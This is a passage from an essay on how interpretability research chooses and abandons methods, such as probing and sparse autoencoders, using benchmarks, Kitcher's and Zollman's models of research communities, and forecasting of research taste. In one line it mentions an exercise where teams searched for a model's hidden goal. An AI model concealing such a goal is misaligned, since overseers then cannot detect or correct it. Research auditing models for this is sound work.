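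Potts sympathises with this but thinks a field without benchmarks is worse for newcomers. If an unknown group's method does well on a shared test, people will look at it. Without such a test, well-known groups get attention whatever they publish, and everyone else has to justify every assumption. Potts started out in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky presented the Minimalist Program in 1995 as a programme rather than a theory, and it is still a programme more than thirty years later. He accepts that benchmarks can tempt people to refine old ideas. His remedy is to make new benchmarks often, which he considers feasible because his group built AxBench in a few months with very little money.

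The two histories mostly support Potts's view. Conneau's ten tasks made probing more uniform, but the results table also included an untrained network alongside the trained ones, so readers could see how small some of the gaps were. AxBench gave people outside the large laboratories a way to challenge SAEs. Its results were also open to correction, and Jørgensen and Hansen showed that poor feature descriptions explained part of the SAEs' low scores. A claim that SAE features looked meaningful would have been much harder to challenge or defend.

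*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that interpretability methods require the extra work of looking inside a model, but compete on practical tasks with methods that don't. As a result, researchers continue whatever work beats the baseline, even if it explains nothing. Marks made a similar objection to the linear probe for harmful requests.

A benchmark can test understanding more directly, as in the exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden goal, though some solutions amounted to a clever search of the training data. Potts offers another kind of evidence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, where he notes that understanding has sometimes led to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing an image network's outputs to design a record-setting classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, a type of attention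 head, later helped people design new language models. He picked these examples for their success, so they show that understanding can lead to better models but not how often it does.

### When everyone chooses the same method

The best choice for each researcher or team may be a poor one for the research community as a whole. The philosopher Philip Kitcher described this problem in 1990.

Suppose ten researchers can use method A or method B. If all ten use A, they have a 60% chance of solving their problem, and if all ten use B, they have a 40% chance. Each extra person helps less than the last, so with five people on each, A has a 50% chance and B has 30%. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

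1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%

The group does best when its members split between methods, but if each researcher asks only which method is more likely to work, they will all choose method A.

Kitcher observed that ambition can solve this problem. If all ten researchers work on A and share the credit equally, each can expect 6% of it. A researcher who moves to B alone might have only a 10% chance of success. But even if she had to give up half the credit whenever A also succeeded, she could expect 7%, so wanting credit would lead her to do what is best for the group.

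In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled how scientists choose between methods as they gather evidence. In his model, nobody knows how good the newer method is. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, sees the results of the colleagues she is linked to, and updates her beliefs. If everyone drops the newer method, no more evidence about it arrives, so an early mistake becomes permanent.

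In a simplified example, everyone knows that method A works on 50% of projects. Method B's true rate is 60%, but two teams have to estimate it. They start out as optimistic about B as if they had already seen it work on 3 of 5 projects, and they keep using it only while their estimate is above 50%. Each team tries B on three projects. One has no successes and the other has two.

If they don't share results, the unlucky team estimates B's success rate at 3/8 and drops it, while the lucky team estimates 5/8 and continues. If they do share, both estimate 5/11, or 45%, and drop B for good. Suppose instead that they wait longer to share, and the lucky team succeeds in 12 of its next 20 projects. When the lucky team publishes, the unlucky team's estimate rises to 17/31, or 55%, and it returns to B.

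Zollman found the same pattern in simulated communities. Communities where everyone saw everyone else's results agreed faster than those with few links, but settled on the worse method more often. They needed what he called *transient diversity*, disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends. His historical example is the stomach ulcer. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

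Scientists do not always benefit from talking to each other less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the model's settings and found that fewer links help only under some of them, mainly where the problem is hard because the methods are close and data are scarce. The same is true in the two-team example. The table gives the chance that both teams drop B after their first set of projects.

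| Projects per team | B's true success rate | Results shared | Results not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 17.9% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

When one method is clearly better or data is plentiful, secrecy brings almost no benefit. It can also do harm. In the first row, when the teams don't share, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them drops B, and that team then uses the worse method until it hears from the other. Rosenstock and colleagues call cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation", although they accept that transient diversity is valuable. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) compares other ways to achieve it and points out that each can do harm if it keeps a community from agreeing on a method that works.

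Probing does not fit the model well. After researchers stopped treating probes as explanations, they still used them as baselines, so they kept collecting evidence about probes and learned that linear probes beat SAEs at detection. The study of individual neurons may fit better. Cammarata recalls that the field began by looking directly at neurons and turned to other methods after finding puzzling cases, such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If his working hypothesis is right, the field gave up on a good method because of misleading early results, much as ulcer researchers did.

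The model also assumes that scientists can tell when a method has worked, but interpretability researchers often disagree about that. One group may count a particular probe accuracy or readable SAE feature as a success when another group does not. Agreeing on a test might resolve this, but sharing more results would not.

### What "research taste" could mean

People on both sides appeal to research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions are worth working on. This could be a skill that we can measure, but crediting researchers with taste only after their projects succeed doesn't explain their success.

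Before a set of projects begins, people would write down the probability that each will succeed. They would also agree on what counts as success, such as another group using the method within two years for something other than studying the method itself. Each person's score would be the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose 5 of 20 projects succeed. Someone who gave every project 25% scores 0.19. A second forecaster, who gave 70% to six projects, of which four succeeded, and 10% to the other fourteen, of which one succeeded, scores 0.11. If the second forecaster kept doing better than the flat forecast on new sets of projects, it would be reasonable to say that she had taste.

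A team's own successes are a poor measure of its research taste. Lindsey's group sees new models before almost anyone else, so it might find interesting things with only average judgement. A respected researcher's choice can also make a project succeed by attracting people and money. Asking people to rate projects that strangers are about to run would be a fairer test.

There are few forecasts of how well interpretability methods will work. The Google DeepMind team's prediction about SAE probes was mostly wrong, while Potts's early warning about SAEs has held up better. A commenter on the team's post, who had left mechanistic interpretability off a list of research priorities in 2021, wrote that the disappointment with it was entirely foreseeable. But someone who doubts every new method will be right about each one that disappoints, so to judge a skeptic's record we would also need to know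 which good methods they dismissed.

### How far two cases can go

Two examples, probing and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are not enough to show that popular methods usually disappoint. Both became popular quickly and then lost standing. But if only half of popular methods disappointed, two chosen at random would both disappoint a quarter of the time. Even if the share were 22%, both would disappoint about one time in twenty.

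Probing and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are not a random sample of methods, because people write histories of methods that rose and fell. Studying methods that deserved their popularity, or good ones that never caught on, might lead to the opposite advice. The two cases are also not independent, since critics of SAEs could learn from the dispute over probing and compared SAEs against probes. Nobody knows what the field would have found if the people who trained probes from 2016 to 2020 had worked on interventions instead.

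If an untrained network scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is poor evidence that the network learned anything from training, even if this has happened only once. General rules about how quickly to adopt or leave a popular method need more cases than the two available so far.
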